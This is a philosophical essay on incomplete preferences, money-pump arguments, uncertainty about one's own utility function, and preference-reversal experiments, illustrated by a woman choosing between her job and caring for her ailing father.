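John Broome has proposed that the word "better" is vague, like "bald". *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) contrasts this explanation with a real gap in the ranking, using the example of a person who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. If her preferences are incomplete, three claims are false: that she prefers the clarinet, that she prefers the law and that she is indifferent. If her preferences are merely indeterminate, one of these claims is true, but nothing determines which. Each way of making her preferences precise would give a complete ranking, but different ways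 would give different rankings.

Chang's own explanation is that the options are on a par. She holds that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, which makes parity a fourth relation. Her main argument compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, starting with a terrible one and improving by tiny steps up to Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than the terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that no tiny step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even if neither is more creative and a small improvement in one would not make him the more creative. Anyone who accepts vagueness can reject the claim about tiny steps, since removing hairs one at a time also turns a man who is clearly not bald into one who clearly is, with no sharp boundary on the way.

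Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, distinguishes parity, a relation between the values of things, from what he calls ambivalence, a state of the person choosing. Ana could be ambivalent even if moving in were the better option. If she is ambivalent or the options are on a par, more evidence about her present values will not give her a ranking, though Chang thinks she could still settle the choice by committing to one option.

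### A set of functions and two rules for choosing

Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, showed in 1962 how much of the theory holds without it. A single function can still agree with every preference the agent has, but it also ranks pairs that the agent does not. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this problem in 2004 by using a set of functions. If an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's on every function in U. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes this as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences.

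Suppose Ana's set contains two functions. Both assign 0.5 to the job and 0.51 to the job with a raise, but one assigns 0.7 to moving in and the other assigns 0.3. Both rank the job higher with the raise, so she prefers it with the raise. But one function ranks moving in above the job and the other ranks it below, with or without the raise, so she has no preference between the job and moving in. She would prefer the job if the raise were large enough to lift it above 0.7 on both functions.

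A set of functions describes Ana but doesn't determine what she should do. Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that no other available option beats. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) states the same rule for a shopper, who may buy any affordable bundle if she prefers no other affordable bundle to it. Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that are best on at least one function in the set. Sen's and Levi's rules agree when there are two options but can differ when there are three. Suppose Ana could also work half-time and spend long weekends with her father, and her functions are now these.

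| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping the job | 0 | 1 |
| Working half-time | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sen's rule permits all three, because nothing beats half-time work on both functions. Levi's rule excludes half-time work, because it is best on neither. Adding weighted averages of the two functions to the set would not change this, since either moving in or keeping the job scores at least 0.5 on every such average. If half-time work scored 0.6, it would be best on the equally weighted average, and Levi's rule would permit it if Ana's set included that average.

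There is an argument for Levi's rule here. A coin toss between moving in and keeping the job has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, so Ana prefers the toss to half-time work. But she prefers neither result of the toss to half-time work, which is strange. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* introduces a principle that forbids this pattern by allowing an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Complete preferences that fit expected utility always satisfy the principle, but for incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options, it conflicts with independence. Ana would therefore have to accept that she can prefer a coin toss to a compromise without preferring either result of the toss to it, or stop evaluating gambles by their expected utility on each function. Many people would readily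 take the compromise, though some of them may assign it a utility above 0.4.

### Two keepsakes in closed boxes

Caspar Hare found a case in which it is unclear whether an agent with a gap in her ranking has a preference. Ana's father offers her one of two keepsakes, his wedding album or his watch. She cannot rank them, and adding a dollar to either one would not change that. The keepsakes are in two closed boxes, and a coin toss decided which went into which. He puts a dollar on the left box and says she can keep the dollar if she takes that box.

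One argument favours the left box. Each box gives her an even chance of the album and an even chance of the watch, and the left one also gives her a dollar. Suppose one of her utility functions assigns 10 to the album and 4 to the watch, the other reverses these numbers, and a dollar adds 0.1 on both. The left box then has an expected utility of 7.1 on both functions, and the right box has 7.

The opposing argument starts from what Ana would think if she looked inside. She would find either the album or the watch in the left box, along with a dollar, and the other item in the right box. Either way, she would have no preference between the boxes. She knows this already, so it seems she may also have no preference while the boxes are closed.

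Hare's answer in *Take the sugar* (2010) is to take the sugar. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the two positions prospectism and deferentialism. Under prospectism, Ana should compare the prospects she faces, given what she knows, while deferentialism lets her adopt the attitude she would have if she knew more. The review applies both to a rescuer who has no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving another in two and a half. If the rescuer doesn't know who is in which situation, deferentialism still lets her have no preference, but prospectism requires the quicker rescue.

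Both views permit Ana to take the dollar, and they disagree only about whether she must. Prospectism seems the better guide for someone who has to choose before looking. Ana would not object to the left box if she knew the contents, and before she knows them, she has a reason to take it on every function in her set. Opponents of prospectism answer that this reason is a weak basis for a requirement, because she knows it would disappear once she saw the contents. Doody proves that any decision theory for ambivalent agents must violate at least one of several constraints that are each plausible on their own.

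### Trading down to something worse

According to the money-pump argument, a gap in Ana's ranking could leave her worse off after several choices in a row, even if she picks a permitted option each time. The best-known money pump involves someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

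Ana's preferences contain no cycle, but they may still lead her to a loss. Suppose she has the job with the raise. She doesn't prefer it to moving in, so she resigns and makes arrangements to move. Then the company offers her the job back at the old salary. She doesn't prefer moving in to that job, so she accepts. She ends up with a worse option than the one she started with, even though she knew from the start that both choices would come up. Thornley credits this money pump to Chang (1997).

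Ana's preferences permit her to make both swaps or to refuse either one, so nobody could rely on this pump to exploit her. Gustafsson accepts this but argues that she is irrational anyway. He assumes that paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices in it is. The second choice can't be the irrational one, because by then A-plus is gone and Ana does not prefer B to A, so it must be the first. He also thinks that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the chooser does later, so he concludes that giving up A-plus was irrational even if she then refuses A.

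Gustafsson concludes that an agent with gaps must take precautions. Ana must not give up an option for a later choice that could leave her with something worse but not with something she prefers. This rule protects her from the first pump, but he then designs another that exploits the rule. Ana starts with her job at full pay and can keep it by refusing every offer below. She has no preference between moving in and the job, even when one of them carries one of these losses.

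| Step | If she accepts the offer | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her job with a pay cut of 1,000 dollars | Step 2 |
| 2 | Her job with a pay cut of 2,000 dollars | Step 3 |
| 3 | Moving in | Step 4 |
| 4 | Moving in and losing 1,000 dollars | Her job at full pay |

She reasons backwards from the end. At step 4 she might choose either option, so refusing at step 3 could leave her with the father's house and a loss of 1,000 dollars. It could not get her anything she prefers to moving in without the loss, so under the rule she must accept at step 3. Her choice at step 2 is therefore between the larger pay cut and moving in, and the rule permits either. This means that refusing at step 1 could end in the larger pay cut and could not lead to anything she prefers to the smaller one. Under the rule she must accept the smaller cut immediately, even though she could have kept her full pay.

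This is a forcing pump, but only for someone who accepts the rule about precautions. An ordinary person would expect Ana to refuse four bad or unnecessary offers and keep her job. Gustafsson answers that she cannot count on herself to refuse the last one, because accepting it would not be irrational when she got there.

He takes the mere possibility of such a series of offers to show that Ana's preferences are irrational, which is different from claiming that she will lose money. He does not say that anyone is likely to face such a series, or that Ana would benefit from filling the gaps in her preferences.

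### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Thornley replies that Ana can follow a policy of never choosing an option she finds worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, she refuses A. In the longer series she refuses every offer, including the last, because at step 3 she turned down the chance to move in without a loss.

The policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would make her act against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so she would have seen that turning down X could lead only to something worse, and she would have kept X.

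Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited as proof that any agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy worse than another it had available, and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are not about such losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about worse strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, and Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail without it. One could object that an exploiter may swap goods Ana does not rank in whichever direction suits him, since she has no preference that would make her refuse, but she also has no preference that would make her accept.

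Gustafsson considers a policy like Thornley's and objects to its reliance on the past. Suppose a colleague of Ana's has the same preferences and the same choice between moving in with her own father and taking the job at the old salary, but was never offered a raise. The policy lets the colleague take the job but forbids Ana to take it. Yet Ana can no longer get the raise, so it is a sunk cost, and it is hard to say why it should matter to her now.

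The objection is good against the claim that Ana would be irrational to take the job, but much weaker against the claim that she can avoid the loss. People who honour sunk costs usually go wrong because they give up something better, like the person who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. Ana gives up nothing she prefers by staying with her father. She needs some way to choose between two permitted options, and remembering the raise is better than tossing a coin because it guarantees that she never ends up with less than she could have kept. Gustafsson accepts that someone who follows a plan until she prefers to abandon it never chooses against her preferences. He objects that it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan.

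In choices about loved ones, the past often also changes which options are available. By the time the company offers Ana her job back, her father may have dismissed his carer because of her promise. Gustafsson argues that having adopted a plan does not in itself give anyone a reason to stick to it, but a promise to her father is more than a plan. It belongs in the description of the outcome, and it may lead Ana to prefer staying.

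The policy has a weakness when events surprise Ana. Suppose she turns down the raise to move in, and her father then has to go into a nursing home. She can now take her old job at the old salary or have no job. Both are worse than the job with the raise, so the policy forbids both, and she cannot obey it. Petersen's version, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), avoids this problem. Under it, Ana first considers the plans that are acceptable to her now, and uses the past only to choose among those. The old job is the only acceptable plan left, so she takes it.

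Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never carries out a plan that was worse than another it had available, even in a wide range of cases where outcomes are uncertain. In place of full transitivity, the proof requires only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that agents with gaps in their preferences can be rational across a series of choices, using the example of a traveller who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. His solution implies that what an agent may rationally choose depends on its preferences less directly than decision theorists usually assume.

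### Whether the policy gives Ana a ranking after all

Once Ana has turned down the raise, she will reliably choose moving in with her father over the job at its old salary. An observer who met her then might say that she now prefers moving in, and that she has avoided the money pump only by acquiring the ranking she lacked. If each refusal filled another gap in her ranking, she would eventually behave like someone with a complete one, and the defence of incomplete preferences would have achieved little.

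Petersen replies that a predictable choice need not express a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards either one at random. Its destination is then predictable, but it could have gone the other way, just as Ana could have kept the raise. When a series of choices includes options she had never thought of, Petersen finds that the rule can fix some of her later choices, but he proves that some sets of options remain unranked no matter how many choices she faces.

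*Why not subagents* discusses a stronger worry, that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. An agent that is as likely to end up with A as with A-plus could commit in advance to certain trades and so end up with A-plus more often. Enough of these commitments would complete its preferences. A reply there points out that the policy of refusing worse options already has this effect, so the agent gains nothing more by committing. The reply is convincing for an agent that foresees the trades. Ana usually will not foresee them, and she may sometimes do better with a firm ranking than with a policy that depends on foresight.

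### What forced choices reveal

Ana has to choose even if she has no ranking, and her choices can mislead anyone who tries to infer her preferences from them. Suppose she chooses her father over the job with the raise on Monday, the job with the raise over the job without it on Tuesday, and the job without it over her father on Wednesday. Her choices form a cycle, although her preferences are transitive but incomplete. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* discusses consumers whose choices are cyclic for this reason.

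*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines the same problem for a machine that learns what a person wants from her choices. It draws on evidence that people often first rule out any option they like less than another, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, which may be partly random. If the machine assumes that a person's preferences are complete, it will mistake fully rational choices of this kind for errors. Ana's answers to the gamble questions could mislead her in the same way.

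Real people may have preferences that are both incomplete and intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both in its data on choice under uncertainty. According to the paper, the standard models drop completeness and keep transitivity, or the reverse, and nobody has yet tested a model that drops both in the form economists normally use. This matters for the reply to Gustafsson, because Thornley's argument assumes transitive strict preferences and Petersen's rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. Someone whose preferences contain both a gap and a true cycle could find that following Thornley's policy required her to act against them. The data concern choices like those of an investor dividing money among assets, so they show little about how often people have cycles in choices involving a parent.

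### Gaps and comparisons nobody has made yet

On Gustafsson's view, to prefer one option to another is to be disposed to rank it higher if one compared them. Ana's preferences can therefore be complete even if she has not yet formed an opinion about every pair of options she could face. She needs only a procedure that would give her a ranking whenever she compared two options. She has a gap only if she would still have no ranking after comparing them.

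On this reading, even a successful money-pump argument would not show that Ana should fill in a table in advance. A procedure she could apply when the choice came would be enough, provided that the ranking it would give was already settled. Suppose she would rank moving in higher if she talked to her brother first, and the job higher if she talked to her manager first. Comparing the options would then produce a ranking, but she would have no disposition to reach either ranking in particular, and it is unclear whether Gustafsson's definition counts her preferences as complete.

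Gustafsson considers someone who fills a gap in her preferences only when she has to choose. He answers that if she has to fill the gap to escape the money pump, the gap was irrational. But this answer applies to someone who has compared the options and found no ranking. If Ana has not yet worked out what she owes her father, she can do so when she first has to choose between the raise and moving in. If she comes to prefer moving in, she will turn down the old job because she wants to stay with him, whether or not she remembers the raise.

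## Acting on a utility function that is definite but unknown

Suppose Ana's ranking has no gaps, so there is a fact about whether her father's last lucid months matter more to her than her work, but she doesn't know it yet. She already averages over how fast the disease might progress, so she might average over her possible utility functions in the same way. If that works, a person can act on her own utility function without knowing what it is.

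Ana has two candidates for her utility function. She gives a 60 per cent probability to the first, in which her work matters more, and 40 per cent to the second, in which her father does. The numbers below already reflect how fast he may decline.

| | First candidate (60 per cent) | Second candidate (40 per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her job | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ana moves in | 0 | 10 | 4 |

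She should keep her job. In general, if each candidate utility function uᵢ has probability pᵢ of being the right one, an act a scores Σ pᵢuᵢ(a), and she picks the act with the highest score.

Most philosophical work on this rule concerns moral uncertainty, in which someone knows the facts but not which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a version of the rule as the default. Their version averages choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Boutilier (2003) examined the rule for computer programs that make decisions for a user whose utilities are unknown, and called the score "expected expected utility".

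The rule is attractive mainly because it takes into account how much is at stake. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares it to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though a crash is unlikely. If the job scored only 1 point higher on the first candidate function, instead of 10, it would average 0.6 and moving in would still average 4. Ana would then move in, even though she thought her work probably mattered more.

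### Doubling one candidate's numbers

Suppose Ana replaces the 10 in the second candidate utility function with a 20. The function still represents the same preferences, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But moving in now averages 8 and keeping the job averages 6, so under the rule Ana should move in, even though she has learned nothing new about herself.

Only the choice of unit causes this problem. If she adds 100 to both of the second candidate's numbers, the expected utility of both options rises by 40 and their ranking stays the same, as long as her choice doesn't affect which candidate is right. If she instead multiplies both numbers by k, moving in ranks higher when k is more than 1.5.

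The axioms do not determine what k should be. They derive one function from one set of preferences, and the gamble method compares differences within that function. To fix k, Ana would have to compare what she gains by keeping the job if the first candidate is right with what she gains by moving in if the second is right. Neither candidate contains that comparison. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging the candidates without such a comparison to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. So even if exactly one candidate is right and it is definite, there could still be no fact about how Ana should hedge between the two.

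In some cases the comparison is easy. The online essay *Utility Quilting* (2013) describes a diner who must order soup or a bagel before he knows whether his teeth will hurt. He prefers soup if they do and the bagel if they don't, and he puts the chance of sore teeth at 30 per cent. If the bagel's better taste matters a fifth as much to him as avoiding the pain, soup scores 0.3 and the bagel 0.14, so he orders soup. He can make this comparison because he knows what pain and tasty bagels are like and cares about both. His two utility functions are parts of a single function that covers meals and the state of his teeth.

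Ana could try to do the same by asking herself which mistake would be worse. She could also ask how likely the second candidate would have to be for her to be indifferent between her options. If her answer is 25 per cent, k is 3, because 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. She actually gives the second candidate 40 per cent, so moving in would score 12 and the job 6. This applies the gamble method to her uncertainty about herself. It works if she has a settled view of how bad each mistake would be, but much of what she doesn't know is how bad it would be to fail her father.

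She might respond by assigning probabilities to different values of k. *Utility Quilting* suggests using the average, but the average depends on which candidate's scale she holds fixed. Suppose she thinks the second candidate's unit is equally likely to be worth four of the first's or a quarter of one. If she holds the first scale fixed, the second gets an average weight of 2.125, and moving in wins by 8.5 to 6. If she holds the second scale fixed, the first gets that average weight instead, and the job wins by 12.75 to 4.

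A realist about utilities has a better answer. If desires have real strengths, as particles have electric charge, the version with a 10 and the version with a 20 are different hypotheses about how much Ana cares, and each can have its own probability. MacAskill proposed a view like this for moral theories in 2014, and *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* also uses an absolute notion of value, not a merely comparative one. For a constructivist, who derives utilities from preferences, the two versions are the same hypothesis. Even a realist has to explain how Ana could learn how strong her desires are, because she would answer questions about gambles the same way on either version.

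### Putting the candidates on a common scale

One proposed repair is to find something the candidates agree on and use it as the unit. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* attributes versions of this repair to Ross and Tarsney. To show how it can go wrong, MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits to people who are worse off. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories hold that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one looks like a natural unit.

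Suppose well-being is measured in years of life and the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total. If the women are 16 and saving one gives her nine more years, saving her is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the same nine years are worth 9 to the utilitarian but about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals more than sixteen utilitarian ones. The theories agree in both cases, but the exchange rate between their units is different in each.

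Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into two classes. Their example is Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and the rest to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. If the gap between the best and worst possible acts is the same on both theories, a lie is as bad on the first as 10 billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie would then have to tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory were far below 1 per cent.

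They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. They argue that theories which cannot be compared should have equal influence. A function that gave every option the same number would never affect a choice, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its function lies from a uniform one. Equal distances require equal variances. Equalising the variance scales down the values of the theory that forbids lying, because that theory puts nearly every act at one end of its scale or the other.

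Either method would stop the doubling from changing Ana's decision. But when she has only two options, both methods make the gap between them the same size on each candidate. The rule then selects the job because 60 per cent is more than 40, and it loses the sensitivity to stakes that made it attractive. The same happens if she has to choose between phoning her father and finishing a report. The first candidate may put the report very slightly above the call, and the second may put the call far above the report, compared with the gaps each assigns between other options. Normalising over these two options would still make the differences equal. Normalising over every conceivable option would avoid this, but nobody can survey them all. MacAskill and colleagues favour using only the options at hand, though they say they are not confident about it.

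The appeal to equal say is also weaker for Ana than for someone choosing between moral theories. Andrew Sepielli pointed out that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and Ana's candidates are only guesses about herself. MacAskill and colleagues accept his point where theories can be compared, and equalise variance only where there is no fact about how they compare. If Ana thinks that failing her father would be the worse mistake, she should use that judgement instead of equalising anything. If she has no such judgement, equalising variance gives her a decision but little reason to think it serves what she values.

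Makins proposes using the chooser's own desires as the scale. He imagines a lottery winner deciding whether to give the money to an effective malaria charity or to close relatives. An impartial theory assigns 1,000 to the charity and 10 to the family, while a theory of special obligations assigns them 40 and 60. Even if the winner thinks the second theory is more likely, at 60 per cent, giving to the charity has the higher expected value, 424 to 40, because the first theory's numbers are so much larger. Makins calls this effect swamping. To avoid it, he would ask how much the winner would desire each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Someone whose wish to help her family would stay strong even if the impartial theory were true could then reasonably favour them.

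This remedy is sensible for people who know what they want and are unsure what morality requires. It helps Ana less, because it relies on her desires to set the scale, and she is trying to find out what those desires are.

### Rules that need no common scale

Ana could follow the candidate utility function she thinks most likely and keep her job. But this rule ignores the stakes, and its result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she notices that the first candidate comes in two versions, each with a probability of 30 per cent. In one she values her work for its own sake, and in the other she values the independence it gives her. The second candidate, at 40 per cent, is now the most likely, so under the rule she would move in.

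The Borda rule, from voting theory, uses each candidate utility function's whole ranking of the options. Under each one, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Ana multiplies these scores by the candidates' probabilities and adds them up. With only two options, the job again has the higher total.

Suppose she could also work half-time, and both candidate utility functions score this 9 out of 10, just below their top option. Half-time work then averages 9 on the original scales, far ahead of the job's 6. The Borda rule still recommends the job, which it scores at 0.4, against 0 for half-time work and −0.4 for moving in. The rule uses only the rankings, so it ignores that half-time work is a close second on both. MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule for this reason when theories specify how much better one option is than another, but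 keep it for theories that only rank the options.

Under this rule, options that Ana would never take can also change her decision. Suppose her third option, instead of half-time work, is to resign and rent a flat near her father. She would see less of him and pay more than if she moved in, so both candidates rank the flat below moving in. The first ranks it last and the second ranks it above the job. Moving in now scores 0.8 and the job scores 0.4, so her decision changes to moving in.

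MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem with duplicate options, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. They solve it by giving each option a size and making duplicates share the size of the original. But the flat is not an exact duplicate. If the job has a size of one half and moving in shares the other half equally with the flat, moving in still scores higher, 0.15 to 0.1.

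### A month's leave before deciding

Ana may not have to decide yet. Suppose she can take a month's unpaid leave to live with her father, and by the end she will know which candidate is right. She then returns to her job if it is the first and stays with him if it is the second. Either choice gives her 10, and the leave lowers her utility by 1 on either candidate, so on the original scales taking the leave scores 9, compared with 6 for keeping the job now.

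The leave is worth taking as long as its drawbacks subtract less than 4 from her score. It doesn't have to be fully informative. If it points her to the right candidate with probability r, whichever candidate that is, and she follows it, she scores 10r − 1, which is more than 6 if r is above 70 per cent. If the leave is fully informative but the company might fill her job while she is away, she should still go if the chance of losing it is below 50 per cent.

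The leave also makes the scale problem less pressing. Once Ana knows which candidate is right, she no longer needs to compare it with the other. She still needs a common scale to decide whether to take the leave, but a wide range of scales gives the same answer. If she multiplies the second candidate's numbers by k, including the cost of the leave, the leave scores 5.4 + 3.6k, the job scores 6 and moving in scores 4k. The leave is best for every k between one sixth and 13.5.

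David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) gave a general account of why people value keeping their options open. Someone who knows what she will choose gains nothing from having other options, so a set of options is worth as much to her as its best member. Kreps considered people who may value two sets together more than either one alone. He proved that, under certain conditions, they choose between sets as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. If Ana will know her values when she chooses, the set containing only the job is worth 6 to her, the set with only moving in is worth 4, and the set with both is worth 10.

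Sadowski's *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) points out that representations of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs. In its notation, the value of a set A is V(A) = Σ μ(s) max uₛ(x), where μ(s) is the weight on a possible future taste s and the maximum is over the options x in A. Ana's preferences between sets fit probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent with a top utility of 10 on each candidate. They fit equal probabilities with top utilities of 12 and 8 just as well. The formula uses only the products of probability and utility, so an observer of her preferences faces the scale problem too.

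*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) shows that an observer can separate how likely each taste is from how much it matters by also observing what people later choose. If a diner likes to keep both salad and steak available and then orders steak on seven evenings in ten, that frequency indicates how likely each taste is. Once those likelihoods are known, the diner's preference for flexibility shows how much each taste matters. Ana will decide about her father only once, so there will be no such frequency to observe. Ahn and Sarver also describe people who overlook a taste that they turn out to have. Ana might discover during the leave that she wants neither to live with her father nor to return to her job.

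These calculations assume that the leave reveals a value Ana already has. Living with her father for a month might instead make her attached to living with him. Her 40 per cent would then be the chance that she will come to want this, not the chance that she wants it now. Kreps's theorem applies in both cases, because it requires only that she be uncertain about her future tastes. But the leave is worth 9 by her present values only if it reveals them. If it changes them, she has to decide whether her present or her future values should count.

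Ana may also have left out a harm to her father. If he learns that she is living with him to find out how much he matters to her, he may feel that he is on trial. Cocking and Oakley raise a similar worry, that the conditions on a relationship affect what kind of relationship it is. Ana could reduce this harm by telling him honestly that she wants to spend the month with him and doesn't know what she will do afterwards.

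### What Ana would want after ideal reflection

So far Ana has listed candidates without saying what would make one of them right. A popular answer is that her true utility function is the one she would have after ideal reflection, if she knew all the relevant facts, imagined both lives vividly and had as long as she liked to think. This defines the function indirectly. It could be definite even though nobody will ever carry out the reflection, and Ana could still gather evidence about it by talking to people who have made the same choice or noticing which way she leans when she is rested.

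Two well-known definitions of this kind were proposed as goals for an AI. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that it should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. In 2012 Paul Christiano suggested defining its utility function as whatever a person would write down after deliberating in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. The AI would act on its best estimate of the result, without having to run this process. Ana does the same when she asks what she would think if she understood her situation better.

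An indirect definition does not solve the scale problem by itself. Ana is still uncertain what the reflection would produce, and she needs a common unit to average the possible results. The definition could require her idealised self to score every option from 0 to 1, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1, but that would be Lockhart's proposal again, with the same drawbacks.

Critics of such definitions make the more basic objection that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different values. Suppose an idealised Ana hears from a hundred people who gave up work to care for a parent and a hundred who did not. If she hears the carers first, she may come to see her career as a distraction and judge the others' accounts accordingly. She may instead come to see moving in as a sacrifice no parent should accept if she hears the others first. Either way, she ends up with the same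 information. Information also does not tell her how much weight to give a strong feeling that conflicts with a principle she accepts. Under such definitions, no independent truth about value could settle the matter, because the outcome of the reflection is supposed to be what makes a value hers.

Someone therefore has to choose which process counts. The choice could be based on Ana's present attitudes, but she may be torn about this too, trusting calm reflection on some days and what she feels at her father's bedside on others. Letting her idealised self choose would be circular, because what that self would choose depends on which process is used to idealise her. Requiring only that she approve of the process afterwards would rule out very little, since a thorough brainwashing could leave her grateful for it. And the more the process improves her, the less reason she may have to trust the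 result. If an Ana with perfect knowledge and a vastly larger mind recommended something for reasons the present Ana could not follow, the present Ana would not obviously be wrong to refuse.

Defenders can reply that all reasonable idealisations might converge, though nobody has shown that they do. A more modest reply is that the idealisations need to agree only on some questions. Hardly any version of Ana who had thought carefully would leave her father with no care at all, so doing that would be a mistake by her own standards, even if other questions remained open.

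The modest reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives up the assumption with which Ana began.

If reasonable idealisations disagree about moving in, nothing makes one of them right, so her value on that point is indefinite rather than unknown. Her 60 per cent would then not be the probability of anything. She could still treat her possible idealised selves as advisers, but she would have to decide for herself which to listen to, and in doing so she would partly settle what she values.

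### Working for ends one cannot yet state

Ana also has things to do before she knows what she values. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, writes in an essay on motivation that he can easily list what he is against, including Alzheimer's disease and human extinction, but cannot say exactly what he is for. He thinks that what a person cares about is a fact about that person, so people can be wrong about their own values, and he distrusts anyone who claims to know theirs precisely. Human values came from a long and accidental history, so he does not expect a short description to fit them.

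In one of Soares's examples, a friend eats a sandwich that unexpectedly changes his preferences, so that all he wants is to stare at a white wall undisturbed. Someone who believed in satisfying whatever preferences people have would help him do that. Soares would press a button to restore the friend as he was, out of loyalty to the person and their shared history. A person who had written down preference satisfaction as her utility function might discover from such a case that her actual utility function was different.

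Soares concludes that people can see which direction to go in next without an exact description of their goals. This is often true for Ana. On both of her candidate utility functions, it is better to have a doctor review her father's medicines and to find out what paid care would cost. An act that is better on every candidate is better whatever their probabilities and scales, so she can do these things without solving any of the problems above. But when the company asks whether she is coming back, the better answer on one candidate is the worse answer on the other. More evidence about herself will help her choose only if Soares is right that the facts about what she cares about already exist. Psychologists have found, however, that people sometimes form their preferences while choosing.

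## Evidence that preferences are formed when people choose

If Ana already has a value for her father's last lucid months, different ways of asking about it should lead to the same decision. A utility function would rank her options the same way whether she chose between them directly or put a price on each and compared the prices. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people's answers agree in this way, mostly using gambles and ordinary goods, because experimenters can vary these and pay people according to what they choose.

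### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

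In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually asked a higher price for the riskier one, and 127 of them did so every time they chose the safer bet. In the second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings.

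| | Safer choices followed by a higher price for the riskier bet | Riskier choices followed by a higher price for the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56 per cent | 11 per cent |

Careless mistakes cannot explain these results. Suppose a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and sometimes makes a mistake when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that, for such mistakes alone to produce their data, p(1 − p) would have to be at least 0.27 in each experiment, but it can never exceed 0.25. The participants did not feel indifferent, either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.94. They felt just as strongly about the choices that their prices later contradicted.

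Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. The second experiment fits this explanation. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected prices but not choices, while the size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices. One participant explained that his assessment of the riskier bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

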